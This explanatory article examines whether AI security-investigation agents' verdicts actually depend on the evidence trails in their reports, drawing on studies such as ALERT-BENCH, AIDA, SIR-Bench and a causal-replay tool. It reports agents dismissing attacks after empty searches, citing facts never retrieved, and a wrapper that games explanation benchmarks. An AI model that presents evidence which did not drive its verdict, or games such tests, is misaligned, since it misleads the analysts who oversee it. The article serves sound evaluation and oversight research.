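# Did the Evidence Cause the Verdict? Testing the Reports of AI Investigating Agents

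## What an investigating agent reports, and what it means for evidence to cause a verdict

Organisations that run large computer networks receive far more security warnings than their staff can examine. Some now give the warnings to an investigating agent, a language model that chooses which records to search, reads the results and returns a verdict. The verdict is usually either *benign*, which closes the case, or *malicious*, which escalates it to a person. Similar agents examine suspicious emails, program files and source code. Each verdict comes with a report containing an evidence trail, which consists of the queries, results and reasons that the agent presents as the basis of its verdict.

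This arrangement does not guarantee that the evidence produced the verdict. A language model can settle on "benign" from the wording of a warning, run its searches anyway and attach whatever they return. The finished report may be identical to one in which the search results determined the verdict. To tell the two cases apart, researchers remove, replace or falsify a piece of evidence and measure whether the verdict changes.

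### An alert, three queries and a verdict

Take an invented case. Someone logs in to the account of d.hale, who works in the accounts department of a company in Leeds, at 02:14 on a Tuesday. The password is right, but the login comes from Lisbon, and the account has never logged in from Portugal. A detection rule raises an alert: "successful login from new country". The previous login was in Leeds at 17:52 on Monday, which leaves time for a flight. (Many systems have a separate rule for journeys nobody could make. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, a study of a team of agents that sorts alerts, give the condition as two logins more than 500 miles apart in an infeasible time.)

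The agent receives the alert and runs three queries:

1. It searches the account's sign-in log for the past 30 days and finds 58 earlier logins, all from Leeds. The Lisbon login also passed the second check, a prompt on the employee's phone.
2. It looks up the employee in the company's travel system and finds an approved business trip to Lisbon, Monday to Thursday.
3. It searches the mailbox for activity in the hour after the login. Someone opened nine messages, downloaded nothing and created no rule forwarding mail to an outside address, which is a common way for an intruder to keep reading.

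The agent then reports a verdict of benign with high confidence. Its explanation is that the user is in Lisbon on an approved trip, the login passed the phone check, and nothing suspicious followed. The report lists the three queries and their results underneath.

Real reports have a similar structure. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a summary with a disposition (true or false positive), a confidence level and an explanation, followed by a timeline of the steps. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built an experimental agent from separate calls to a language model. The first call selects up to four ready-made database queries, may add one of its own, and chooses keywords for a text search. The software runs these, and a second call summarises the results. A third call reads the summary and returns malicious,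 benign, uncertain or a request for another round. In one sample report, the verdict was malicious with confidence 0.9, and the main reason given was 286 failed logins from a single address to the user account "daryl".

### Why a benign verdict is usually the last word

The alerts arrive at a security operations centre (SOC). VITA, Virginia's IT agency, defines a SOC in its glossary entry *Security Operations Center (SOC)* as a central function that monitors an organisation's security and prevents, detects, analyses and responds to incidents. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage, tier-1 triage, in which someone either closes an alert or escalates it for deeper analysis. Analysts at large centres process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and a closed alert may get no further review.

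Vendors have built the same asymmetry into their agents. Google's *Agentic Automation* shows customers how to connect a high-confidence false-positive verdict directly to an action that closes the alert, while less confident ones go to an analyst. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent resolves the reports it classes as false alarms and leaves those it classes as malicious open for a person. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of the emails employees report are false positives, so the agent closes most of the reports it handles.

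A wrong malicious verdict therefore takes up some of an analyst's time, but the analyst can correct it. A wrong benign verdict is a missed attack, and closing the alert removes a chance for someone to notice it. If the Lisbon login came from an intruder who had tricked d.hale into approving the phone prompt, the report above is probably the only one that will ever be written about it.

### Project Ire, and how to read its scores

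The best-known agent of this kind that works on files is Project Ire, a Microsoft prototype. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, from August 2025, describes how it reverse-engineers a program, working out what the program does from the compiled file with no clues about where the file came from. Automated tools first identify the file's type and structure. The system then reconstructs the control flow graph, a map of which parts of the program can run after which. The language model goes through the program function by function, calling decompilers and other tools and summarising what each important function does. Every result enters a "chain of evidence", which Microsoft presents as an auditable trail of how the system reached its conclusion. A validator tool can then compare the report's claims with that chain, drawing on statements supplied by Microsoft's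 reverse engineers. According to the project's current page, Microsoft's *Project Ire*, this check is meant to stop the agent "at the evidence boundary rather than overclaim".

People rely on such a trail. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, recalled several cases in which the agent's reasoning contradicted a human expert's and proved correct. A reviewer who disagrees with the agent has little to go on besides the trail.

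Microsoft reported the agent's precision, which is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and its recall, which is the share of malicious files that it flags. On a public set of Windows drivers, the agent had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83, and it flagged 2% of the benign files. A harder test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify. On those files, the agent had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.26, and it flagged 4% of the benign files.

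Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are malicious before anyone examines any evidence:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Solving this for the base rate gives a little over one half in both of Microsoft's tests. If one file in a hundred were malicious, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 30% on the drivers and 6% on the hard files. Among the hard files that the agent did *not* flag, roughly half were malware. An evidence section that accurately described a file's functions would be little help to someone who relied on one of those wrong benign verdicts.

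In a SOC, base rates are lower and vary widely. Tsegai and colleagues tested agents on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack, a base rate of 18%. Wei and colleagues cite estimates of the false-alarm share ranging from 40–45% to nearly 99%. If one alert in a hundred is malicious, an agent that ignores its evidence and always answers "benign" will be right 99% of the time, with a recall of zero. An agent can therefore be highly accurate even when its evidence trail has no effect on its verdicts.

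### Did the queries happen, do the results support the verdict, did the verdict depend on them?

Microsoft advertises another of its products, the Security Alert Triage Agent, as recording "the evidence used to reach each conclusion". That phrase combines three claims that are not always true together: that the agent ran the queries, that their results support the verdict, and that the verdict depended on those results.

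Suppose the mailbox search in the Lisbon case had covered only the hour before the login. The search ran and correctly returned no forwarding rule, but that result doesn't support the verdict because it has no bearing on what the visitor did after getting in. Now suppose that all three results are sound and relevant, but the agent would have answered "benign" from the alert text alone. The results support the verdict, since they would justify it for anyone who read them, but the verdict did not causally depend on them.

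An agent might also write "the user is on an approved trip" without having opened the travel system. If the statement is true, it supports the verdict, even though the agent ran no query to establish it. Or the travel record might contain a stray comment, "IT has had a lot of false alarms this week", that tips the agent towards closing the case. The verdict then depends on a comment that doesn't justify it.

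*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing evidence through the runs of AI agents. It represents an agent's run as a graph and labels the links between its parts. Three of its nine labels match the three claims.

| Claim about the trail | Label in the survey | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The query happened and the agent received the result | USE | The log kept by the surrounding software |
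| The result supports the verdict | SUPPORT | A third party who reads the two and compares them |
| The verdict depended on the result | DEPEND-ON | A re-run with the result missing or changed |

Whether SUPPORT holds is independent of the agent, so a travel record justifies closing the alert whether or not any agent retrieved it. DEPEND-ON does not indicate truth or relevance. Wang and colleagues discuss a tool output that changes a decision without justifying it, for which they would often record USE and DEPEND-ON but not SUPPORT. They also warn against reading USE as dependence, since a step can take in ten documents and depend on only one.

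The survey also classifies links by how they were recorded. *Instrumented* links are those the software observed and logged as it ran. *Inferred* links are those a person or a model identified afterwards, by judging contents or by experiment. *Declared* links are those the agent itself states when it cites a source or explains its reasons, and Wang and colleagues rank these as the weakest. In the Lisbon report, the three queries are instrumented if the software logged them, while the explanation, "benign because the user is on a trip", is declared. Causal reliance is always inferred, because a log cannot show what would have happened in a different run. None of the systems the survey compares is reported to protect its log against later alteration, so relying on even an instrumented link requires trusting whoever keeps the log.

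Project Ire's validator tests whether the evidence supports the agent's claims. In one of Microsoft's published examples, the agent examined a tool that shuts down antivirus programs and wrongly described one function as a defence against debugging. The validator marked that claim as unsupported. The agent still correctly classified the tool as malicious, based on the code that kills security software. This suggests that the verdict did not depend on the mistaken claim, but Microsoft does not describe a run without it. The company also writes that the final classification draws on the evidence "and its internal model", so the verdict may have causes that do not appear in the chain of evidence.

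### Measuring the effect of one piece of evidence

Causal reliance can be given a number. Let P(malicious | trail) be the share of runs in which the agent returns "malicious" when it sees a given trail. This is a fact about the agent, and it can differ a good deal from the real chance of an attack. Language models vary from one run to the next, so estimating it takes repeated runs. The effect of an item of evidence *e* is then

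effect(*e*) = P(malicious | full trail) − P(malicious | trail without *e*)

A negative effect means that the item pushed the agent towards "benign".

Suppose two agents, A and B, produced the Lisbon report in identical words, and someone then ran each of them 100 times under six conditions. Every condition includes the alert, since without it the agent would have no case to judge. Both the alert and the figures are invented.

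| Results shown with the alert | Agent A: "malicious" in 100 runs | Agent B: "malicious" in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4 | 4 |
| All but the sign-in history | 9 | 4 |
| All but the travel record | 46 | 4 |
| All but the mailbox search | 4 | 5 |
| Travel record only | 10 | 4 |
| None | 70 | 5 |

For agent A, the effect of the travel record is 0.04 − 0.46 = −0.42. The sign-in history has an effect of −0.05 and the mailbox search has none, although the report presents all three side by side. Removing everything gives 0.04 − 0.70 = −0.66, a larger effect than the separate ones combined, because one result can partly substitute for another. Without the travel record, agent A still answers "benign" in 54 runs out of 100. Someone who removed the record once would therefore be more likely than not to see the same verdict, and could wrongly conclude that the record had no effect.

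Two further quantities answer slightly different questions. Necessity asks how much of the verdict's probability disappears when the evidence goes. Sufficiency asks how much of it survives when only that evidence is left. In language processing both got their usual form from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for programs that classify a text and mark the passages, called rationales, that explain the classification. The authors adapted the ideas from earlier work by Yu and colleagues and by Zaidan and colleagues. Their name for the necessity measure is comprehensiveness. Carried over to a benign verdict and a set of evidence *r*, the measures are

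comprehensiveness = P(benign | full trail) − P(benign | trail without *r*)

sufficiency = P(benign | full trail) − P(benign | *r* alone)

Sufficiency is easy to misread because a *low* score means that the evidence suffices. For agent A, the travel record has a comprehensiveness of 0.96 − 0.54 = 0.42 and a sufficiency of 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06. The record matters a great deal, and with the alert it is nearly enough for the verdict. For agent B, the same record scores 0.96 − 0.96 = 0 on both measures. Its sufficiency looks perfect only because agent B calls the login benign whatever it reads. Sufficiency alone cannot identify an agent like this, whose whole trail has a comprehensiveness of just 0.01.

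DeYoung and colleagues wanted these measures because many earlier evaluations had measured how well a program's rationales agreed with passages that people had marked, which tests whether an explanation is plausible to a human reader. Their results on film reviews show that the more plausible of two explanations can pick out words with less influence on the prediction. They scored words for the same classifier by attention, the weight the model internally gives each word, and by LIME, a method that perturbs the text and watches the prediction. The attention scores agreed better with the human markings (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129.

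*ERASER* computes these measures by feeding the model a text with words removed, and a model can treat such a text differently from an ordinary one. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploited this weakness with a wrapper that detects whether the text has been altered. On a set of medical trial reports, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of rationales made of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's score on the task itself stayed at 58.2. An agent that detects a gap in its trail could likewise change its verdict because of the gap, so a large effect after a deletion needs further checking.

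Agent B has a real counterpart. Eilertsen and colleagues ran four smaller language models on web server logs, 100 times each on a half hour containing an attack and 100 times each on a quiet half hour. For the baseline, they skipped the investigation and gave the final model call only the alert, which read "Suspicious behaviour", and an overview of event counts. No model returned "malicious" in any baseline run. With the investigation, each model returned it in 81 to 100 of its 100 runs on the attack, so the trail as a whole had an effect of between +0.81 and +1.00. The comparison is rough because the baseline removed the summarising step along with the evidence, and it covers only one attack scenario.

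We learn more about benign verdicts from the quiet half hour. In the baseline, Google's Gemma 3 answered "benign" every time, often with an empty justification, and so scored 100% correct. It had also answered "benign" every time for the attack. Once it had search results to read, its benign verdicts on the quiet logs fell to 52 and the other 48 became "uncertain".

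## What 6,235 logged alert investigations show, and what logs cannot show

Eilertsen and colleagues could measure the effect of a whole trail because they also ran their models without one. Most records of investigating agents lack that comparison because they are logs of ordinary runs, in which an agent searched, read and decided without intervention. In October 2026 Tsegai and colleagues published an analysis of 6,235 such runs on ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark they built from the 1,247 alerts mentioned earlier.

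### One model organised in five ways

The benchmark uses four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network, replayed into Wazuh, an open-source system that collects logs, applies detection rules and lets analysts search the results. During those days an intruder scanned a web server for hidden directories and for weaknesses in WordPress, the software behind many websites. A few alerts came from scans of other services and from attempts to gain administrator rights.

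An agent received a single alert and had to decide what to look for in the surrounding records, which it could search by rule, machine, time, address or user name. The correct labels stayed hidden until scoring. The 225 alerts that matched an annotated attack event in the recording counted as attacks, and the other 1,022 counted as benign.

Every run used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Only the organisation of the work differed.

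| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Limit on searches | Attacks missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Searches, then answers in a single pass | 3 | 91 |
| ReAct | Reads each result before choosing the next search | 5 | 116 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 5 per run | 122 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 | 115 |
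| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then answers its own checking questions and revises | 10 | 158 |

(The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine follow by arithmetic from the published totals and scores.)

Even Direct-Prompt, the best of the five, gave 40.4% of the attacks a benign verdict. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), was 0.744. CoVe processed more than six times as much text per alert and scored 0.371.

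GPT-4.1 is well behind the models available in late 2026, so these miss rates may not hold for current agents. The logs are still useful because they contain every query, its result and the verdict that followed, and they distinguish queries that the server rejected from those that ran and matched nothing.

### What happened after an empty search

When none of ReAct's searches returned a record, it dismissed 98.6% of the attacks (69 of 70). When at least one search did, it dismissed 30.3% (47 of 155). The corresponding rates were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt. For benign alerts, the dismissal rate differed by at most 2.8 percentage points between investigations that returned records and those that didn't.

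ReAct escalated a smaller share of attacks as empty results accumulated, from 86.5% when no search came back empty to 11.9% after two empty results.

Tsegai and colleagues found that agents did not habitually look harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. One might expect them to, since a person will examine an escalated alert anyway. The number of searches before a dismissal was between 0.86 and 1.25 times the number before an escalation. Four of the five approaches had retrieved less before a dismissal than before an escalation. CoVe, for example, averaged 1.68 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 2.55 before an escalation.

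Asking the model to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts at the review stage, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 right ones wrong. CoVe corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into false alarms, while CoVe reversed verdicts that had correctly identified attacks, and its correct detections fell from 121 to 67.

In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the review retrieved no new records. Since the alert and the evidence stayed the same, something else must have changed the verdict, perhaps the instruction to find fault or the randomness of the model's output. These reversals are the closest the logs come to an experiment, and they suggest that the retrieved evidence had not settled those cases.

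### "Nothing was found" and "nothing is there"

An empty result is information about one query. How much it should reassure anyone depends on whether that query would have found an attack:

odds of an attack after the search = odds before × P(empty result | attack) ÷ P(empty result | benign)

In ALERT-BENCH, the odds that an alert is an attack before any search are 225 to 1,022, or a chance of 18%. If a search always comes back empty for benign alerts and misses one attack in ten, an empty result lowers that chance to about 2%. If the search misses 95 attacks in 100, an empty result lowers it only to 17%. The evidence trail would show "0 records" in both cases.

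The published counts allow a rough check of which kind the agents were running. Across all five approaches, the agents dismissed the alert after retrieving no records in 211 of the 1,125 attack investigations (18.8%) and 937 of the 5,110 benign ones (18.3%). The ratio of these rates is almost exactly 1, so an alert reported as "no related records, benign" was about as likely to be an attack as one drawn at random. The 937 correct dismissals outnumber the 211 wrong ones only because most alerts are benign.

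In a smaller test that Tsegai and colleagues ran on another recording, with an agent they designed, a reasonable search missed an attack. An intruder was guessing directory names on a web server, and one guess raised an alert. The agent searched for the web address in that alert. The other guesses were in the log under other addresses, so the search returned only the original alert, and the agent closed the case.

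A query can also fail without anyone noticing. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested commercial data services that agents use as tools. On one people-search service, a request for staff at the level "vp" in companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people. The same request with "vice_president" returned zero people and no error message, because the service recognized only "vp". When a third request gave the company size with a hyphen instead of the required comma, the service ignored the size limit and returned 160,884 people, the same number as a request with no limit.

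They then gave twelve language models ordinary tasks on such services. In complete runs, the agents noticed the silent failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases they told the user that something did not exist when it did. Using better models did not solve the problem. On one set of tasks, where the tool's description gave only examples of the accepted terms, every model chose a wrong term every time, across 88 attempts in total. Once the researchers listed the accepted terms in the machine-readable part of the description, none of 89 attempts failed this way.

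Several of these authors work for Monid, the company whose platform connected them to the services. The services also sell business data, which may behave differently from a security log. The problem still matters for any evidence trail. A log can distinguish a rejected query from one that returned nothing, as ALERT-BENCH's does, but if the server misreads a query and returns nothing, the log records an ordinary empty result.

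### Why the association does not establish a cause

Empty searches may have caused the agents to dismiss attacks, but the logs are also consistent with explanations in which the search results had no effect.

The kind of alert might influence both the search and the verdict. Suppose there are 200 attack alerts. In half of them, the alert text is obviously suspicious, say because it names a known scanning tool, and in the other half it is vague. Suppose too that an agent decides entirely from the alert text, dismissing 10% of the obvious attacks and 90% of the vague ones whatever its searches return. Finally, suppose an obvious alert contains distinctive terms to search for, so searches on it usually find something. These invented figures show the result:

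| Attack alerts | Dismissed when records were found | Dismissed when no records were found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with obvious text | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 100 with vague text | 18 of 20 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All 200 | 27 of 110 (25%) | 73 of 90 (81%) |

The search result makes no difference within any row of 100 alerts, but in the total it appears to make a difference of 56 percentage points. That is close to the 52.4-point gap between Direct-Prompt's real figures of 27.6% and 80.0%.

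Some kinds of attack in ALERT-BENCH were harder to catch than others. The best approach on the directory scans caught 68.3% of them, and the best on the WordPress scans caught 50.0%. Of the 26 attacks that all five approaches missed, 20 were WordPress scans. The published dismissal rates combine the two kinds, so they don't show how much of the gap would remain within each.

The agent's verdict might also influence the evidence it finds. An agent that already leans towards "benign" after reading the alert may search carelessly, choose a narrow time window and find nothing. The empty result would then appear to explain the verdict, even though the agent's early leaning led to that result.

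Some evidence suggests that the searches mattered. All five approaches agreed on only 58 of the 225 attacks (32 caught by all, 26 missed by all), so the alert alone did not determine the verdict. Tsegai and colleagues also compared Direct-Prompt and ReAct on the 120 attacks for which both had retrieved records. Direct-Prompt escalated 85 of them and ReAct 79, a much smaller gap than on the full set. ReAct more often retrieved no records, which they suggest helps explain why its additional searching did not help. But the 120 attacks include only those for which both search strategies found records, so they may be easier than the rest.

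A fairer comparison would use repeated runs on the same alert, some of which found records and some of which did not. Self-Consistency already investigates each alert three times, so its logs could supply such a comparison. This would remove differences between alerts, but the agent's early inclination in a particular run can still affect both its searches and its verdict. Separating the effect of the search result from that of the inclination requires changing the result itself and letting the agent continue.

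### Two rule numbers identify 220 of the 225 attacks

The alert contains more than its free text. Every Wazuh alert carries the number of the detection rule that raised it, and the agent sees this number before its first search. Tsegai and colleagues publish how many attack and benign alerts each rule produced:

| Rule | What it detects | Attack | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31101 | Web server error (400) | 187 | 0 |
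| 31151 | Repeated errors of that type from one source | 33 | 0 |
| 86601 | Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| 9701 | Successful mail login | 0 | 433 |
| 20101 | Generic intrusion-detection event | 0 | 275 |
| 52507 | Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 others | | 2 | 16 |

Consider a program that makes no searches and answers "malicious" whenever the rule number is 31101 or 31151. The following calculation is not in their paper but uses only the counts above:

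recall = 220 ÷ 225 = 0.978

precision = 220 ÷ 220 = 1

F1 = (2 × 220) ÷ (2 × 220 + 0 false alarms + 5 missed attacks) = 0.989

This program would have outscored every agent in the study. It would be a poor detector anywhere else, because harmless broken requests on a busy public website can trigger the same rules, and choosing these two numbers relied on having seen the labels. But an agent could also score well on this sample without using retrieved evidence, by recognising that a web server error looks more like scanning than a mail login does.

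Further support comes from *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026), which studied simple ways of ranking alerts. One of its eight data sets contains 23,116 Wazuh alerts from the same simulated scenario. Ranking those alerts only by the severity level of the rule that triggered them gave an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same method averaged only 0.72 across all eight data sets and did no better than guessing on two of them, so this data set seems unusually easy.

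Uetz and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a method that needs more computation, including one built on a language model, compare it with low-compute rankings of this kind. Their combination of five such rankings processed 413 alerts a second on a single thread of a desktop computer.

The five approaches scored far below 0.989, so they evidently did not follow the rule numbers. The study includes no test of them on the alert alone, since even Direct-Prompt could search.

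### AIDA, a design that separates investigation from judgement

Tsegai and colleagues used their findings to design an agent called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis). It splits the work between several calls to a language model, which share an append-only ledger, a record that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. An investigation proceeds as follows:

1. The *Strategist* reads the alert and requests searches. Ordinary software runs them and writes the results to the ledger, marking empty results and failed calls as such.
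2. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a *thesis*, a proposed verdict with a confidence level and references to the ledger entries that support it.
3. The *Adversary* reads the thesis and the evidence without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the thesis, or for missing evidence that could change it.
4. The *Judge* weighs the thesis and the challenge against the ledger. It either gives the final verdict or orders another round, up to a limit of three.

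The Judge applies a stricter standard to benign verdicts than to malicious ones. A malicious verdict requires concrete evidence of malicious activity. To close a case as benign, the Judge requires either an affirmative harmless explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing it. A search that finds nothing is not enough by itself.

In one published example, the alert concerned a successful mail login by the user rebecca.blake. The Strategist found seven logins from one address in three minutes and proposed "malicious" with confidence 0.95, on the grounds that no person logs in that often. The Adversary objected that there were no failed attempts or logins from outside the network, and that mail programs often reconnect this way. The Judge agreed and correctly closed the alert.

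On the full sample, AIDA scored an F1 of 0.958. It missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%), sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts and caught 86 of the 91 attacks that Direct-Prompt had missed. It retrieved at least one record for every attack before giving a verdict. It also searched more before dismissing an alert (4.79 searches on average) than before escalating one (2.27).

The improvement is large, but its source is unclear. The Judge overturned the Strategist in 31 of the 1,247 cases, each time removing a false alarm, so it never recovered a missed attack. With GPT-4.1, it also never ordered another round. The fall in missed attacks therefore happened by the time the Strategist committed its thesis, before any challenge to it.

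Experiments with parts of AIDA removed point the same way. They used 300 of the alerts, including 54 attacks:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 0.909 | 0.926 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Without the Judge | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Without the Adversary | 0.929 | 0.963 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| Complete AIDA | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

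The Strategist alone had the same recall as the complete system at less than a fifth of the cost. Removing the Judge and leaving the decision to the Adversary lowered F1, and chance would not easily explain the drop. The complete system's advantages over the Strategist alone and over the version without the Adversary could be due to chance.

The Strategist may have done so much better than Direct-Prompt or ReAct, with the same model and search tools, because its instructions told it to trust the alert. The published instructions say that for scanning attacks the content of the alert is often the only signal, that a lack of related events does not make an alert benign, and that signs of an attacker's tool in the alert are reason enough to escalate. In ALERT-BENCH, 223 of the 225 attacks were scans, and Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording.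 Their experiments removed whole roles but did not test the Strategist without this advice, so they don't show whether the advice caused the gain.

AIDA's errors fit that suspicion, although the numbers are very small. It caught 217 of the 220 directory and WordPress scans, and the two telltale rules also produced 220 alerts. It caught one of the other five attacks, where the rule number would not have revealed the answer and retrieved evidence would have mattered most.

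AIDA still performed well on the second recording, with an F1 of 0.927 on 337 alerts, about 6% of which were attacks. This is evidence that the design works beyond a single scenario, but it doesn't show whether the verdicts depended on the searches. Testing that would require the condition in the bottom row of the Lisbon table, in which the same model receives the same instructions and the alert, but no search results.

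### Measuring depth of investigation

Another way to look beyond the final score is to count what the agent discovered. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alert parroting" for an agent restating the alert as if it were the result of an investigation. The benchmark, from Amazon Web Services, contains 794 cases modelled on 129 real incident patterns. The researchers acted out the attacks in cloud accounts to produce genuine logs, and security engineers then listed the facts a good investigation should find. A fact counts as *novel* if it was not in the alert, is independently relevant to the case and requires a search to discover.

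Their own agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms, but it found far fewer of the novel facts. They report an overall share of 41.9%, which is hard to reconcile with their figures for the four types of attack. Those range from 18.0% to 41.9% and average about 34% when weighted by the number of cases. The gap was widest in cases of malicious files, where the agent recognised 96.3% of the attacks but found 18.0% of the novel facts. Much of what a malicious file does on a machine is never recorded in the cloud activity log that the agent could search, so here too there was an innocent technical explanation for finding nothing.

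The agent used every expected tool in every investigation, so a checklist of tools could not have been used to distinguish deep investigations from shallow ones. Counting novel facts can distinguish them, but even a high count does not establish that those facts affected the verdict. An agent with a low count may still have used its evidence, since a single decisive fact may be enough.

In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) set up cases where the first impression often pointed to the wrong answer. Their agents moderated a discussion forum, reviewed Wikipedia edits and handled refunds at an online shop. The decisive evidence was on another page, such as a user's posting history. The researchers gave each of eight models separate scores for visiting the right pages, reasoning correctly in writing and choosing the right action.

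The agents' decisions scored higher than their reasoning in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and setting in Sakib and colleagues' results table, one fewer than they state. In forum cases that turned on a user's history, the agents scored 5.0% for reasoning and 70.8% for decisions. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the agents bypassed the evidence and relied on surface cues. That is plausible, but there were only six such tasks, the decision score gives partial credit for similar actions, and a model can use a page without explaining it well.

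They also tried giving the agents hints about where to look, which comes closer to an experiment. In the shop, the hints raised the score for visiting the right pages by 16.0 percentage points and the score for decisions by 11.4. For Wikipedia edits, the score for visits rose by 3.2 points, and the score for decisions did not improve on average. However, the hints contained key words from the correct solution, so they may have influenced some decisions directly, without the agent having to find anything.

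In 12.6% of the 2,424 runs, the agents cited facts that appeared neither on the pages they had opened nor in the verified solution. The log alone is enough to detect this because it lists every page the agent opened.

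## Testing causes by editing the record and re-running the agent

Changing a search result and letting the agent continue requires a way to return the agent to an earlier point in its run. Developers also need this to find out which step caused a run to fail.

Asking another language model to read the log and name the faulty step works badly. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, the best method picked the right step about 14% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites that figure and proposes an experiment instead. Its open-source software, CAR, returns the agent to an earlier step, changes something there and re-runs everything that follows.

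### A run as a causal model

Shah writes a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

At step k, the agent decides from a state sₖ, which consists of its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all the messages so far. The action aₖ, such as a database query, is a random draw from the choices the model might make in that state, and oₖ is the result of the action. At the end, a scoring rule supplied by the user gives the whole run an outcome y between 0 and 1. For a security alert, y could be 1 for a malicious verdict and 0 for a benign one.

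This is a structural causal model, in which each quantity depends on earlier ones through a fixed mechanism plus chance. An intervention, written do(·), sets one quantity by hand and leaves the other mechanisms alone. CAR offers five, shown here with examples from the Lisbon login:

| Intervention | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | Nothing, except that the agent decides again at step k | The agent chooses its second query afresh |
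| `do_action` | The agent's action | The mailbox search covers a different hour |
| `do_observation` | The result of an action | The travel system returns a different record |
| `do_context` | The earlier message history | The comment about false alarms disappears |
| `do_policy` | The model, from step k onward | Another model finishes the investigation |

The agent's choices vary from run to run, so CAR continues the run K times after each intervention and reports the share of bad outcomes. It gives that share a Wilson interval, a confidence interval that still works when nearly all runs end the same way. For the difference from the original run, it uses a bootstrap interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the runs already collected. In the Lisbon table, agent A returned "malicious" in 46 of 100 runs without the travel record (95% Wilson interval 37% to 56%) and in 4 of 100 with the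 full trail (2% to 10%). The intervals are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

### The last step at which the outcome could still change

To find the step responsible for a failure, CAR keeps the earlier steps unchanged, resamples step k and runs the agent forward from there. But resampling an early step also lets the agent choose again at every later step.

Suppose the Lisbon login did come from an intruder, who then created a forwarding rule. The agent searched the mailbox for the hour *before* the login, found nothing and wrongly returned "benign". Suppose also that it makes this mistake in half of all runs, and finds the rule and escalates in the other half. Re-running it 100 times from each step might give these invented figures:

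| Step at which the agent decides again | Attack missed, in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Sign-in search | 51 |
| Travel search | 49 |
| Mailbox search | 50 |
| Verdict | 100 |

The sign-in search looks as important as the mailbox search, although it had nothing to do with the mistake. Shah's *point-of-commitment* rule deals with this by selecting the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is the mailbox search. Once the agent has the empty result, letting it decide again no longer prevents the mistake.

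The step the rule selects depends on the number of continuations. If deciding again at the verdict would rescue one run in ten, ten continuations would include no rescue about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the rule would then select an earlier step. With several hundred continuations, it would select the verdict.

Resampling is also unsuited to testing evidence, because it redraws the agent's decisions but leaves the records unchanged. Suppose an agent always runs the same three queries and always answers "benign" once it sees an approved trip. Resampling any step changes nothing, so CAR would find no responsible step, even though the travel record determines every verdict. We need `do_observation` or `do_context` to detect the record's effect.

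Shah validated the method only on synthetic models, small artificial systems with a planted cause. In one, the second of three steps determined the outcome, and CAR identified it. Such a test can catch errors in the arithmetic but can't show how well the method works on a real agent with a long message history. The demonstrations with agents used simulated tools.

### An ablation procedure for one case

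The procedure below adapts CAR's interventions to test a single item of evidence in a benign-or-malicious case. Shah did not try it on security alerts.

1. Save everything the agent had in front of it just before the verdict, along with the version and settings of the model.
2. Decide which item to test, which verdict to count and how many runs to make. Do this before looking at any results, and count "uncertain" separately.
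3. Ask for a verdict from the unedited record that many times. This is the control.
4. Replace the item with neutral text of equal length, and ask the same number of times.
5. Restore the item, make a similar replacement somewhere that should not matter, and ask again.
6. Subtract the share in step 4 from the share in step 3, which gives the effect defined earlier, and attach a confidence interval.

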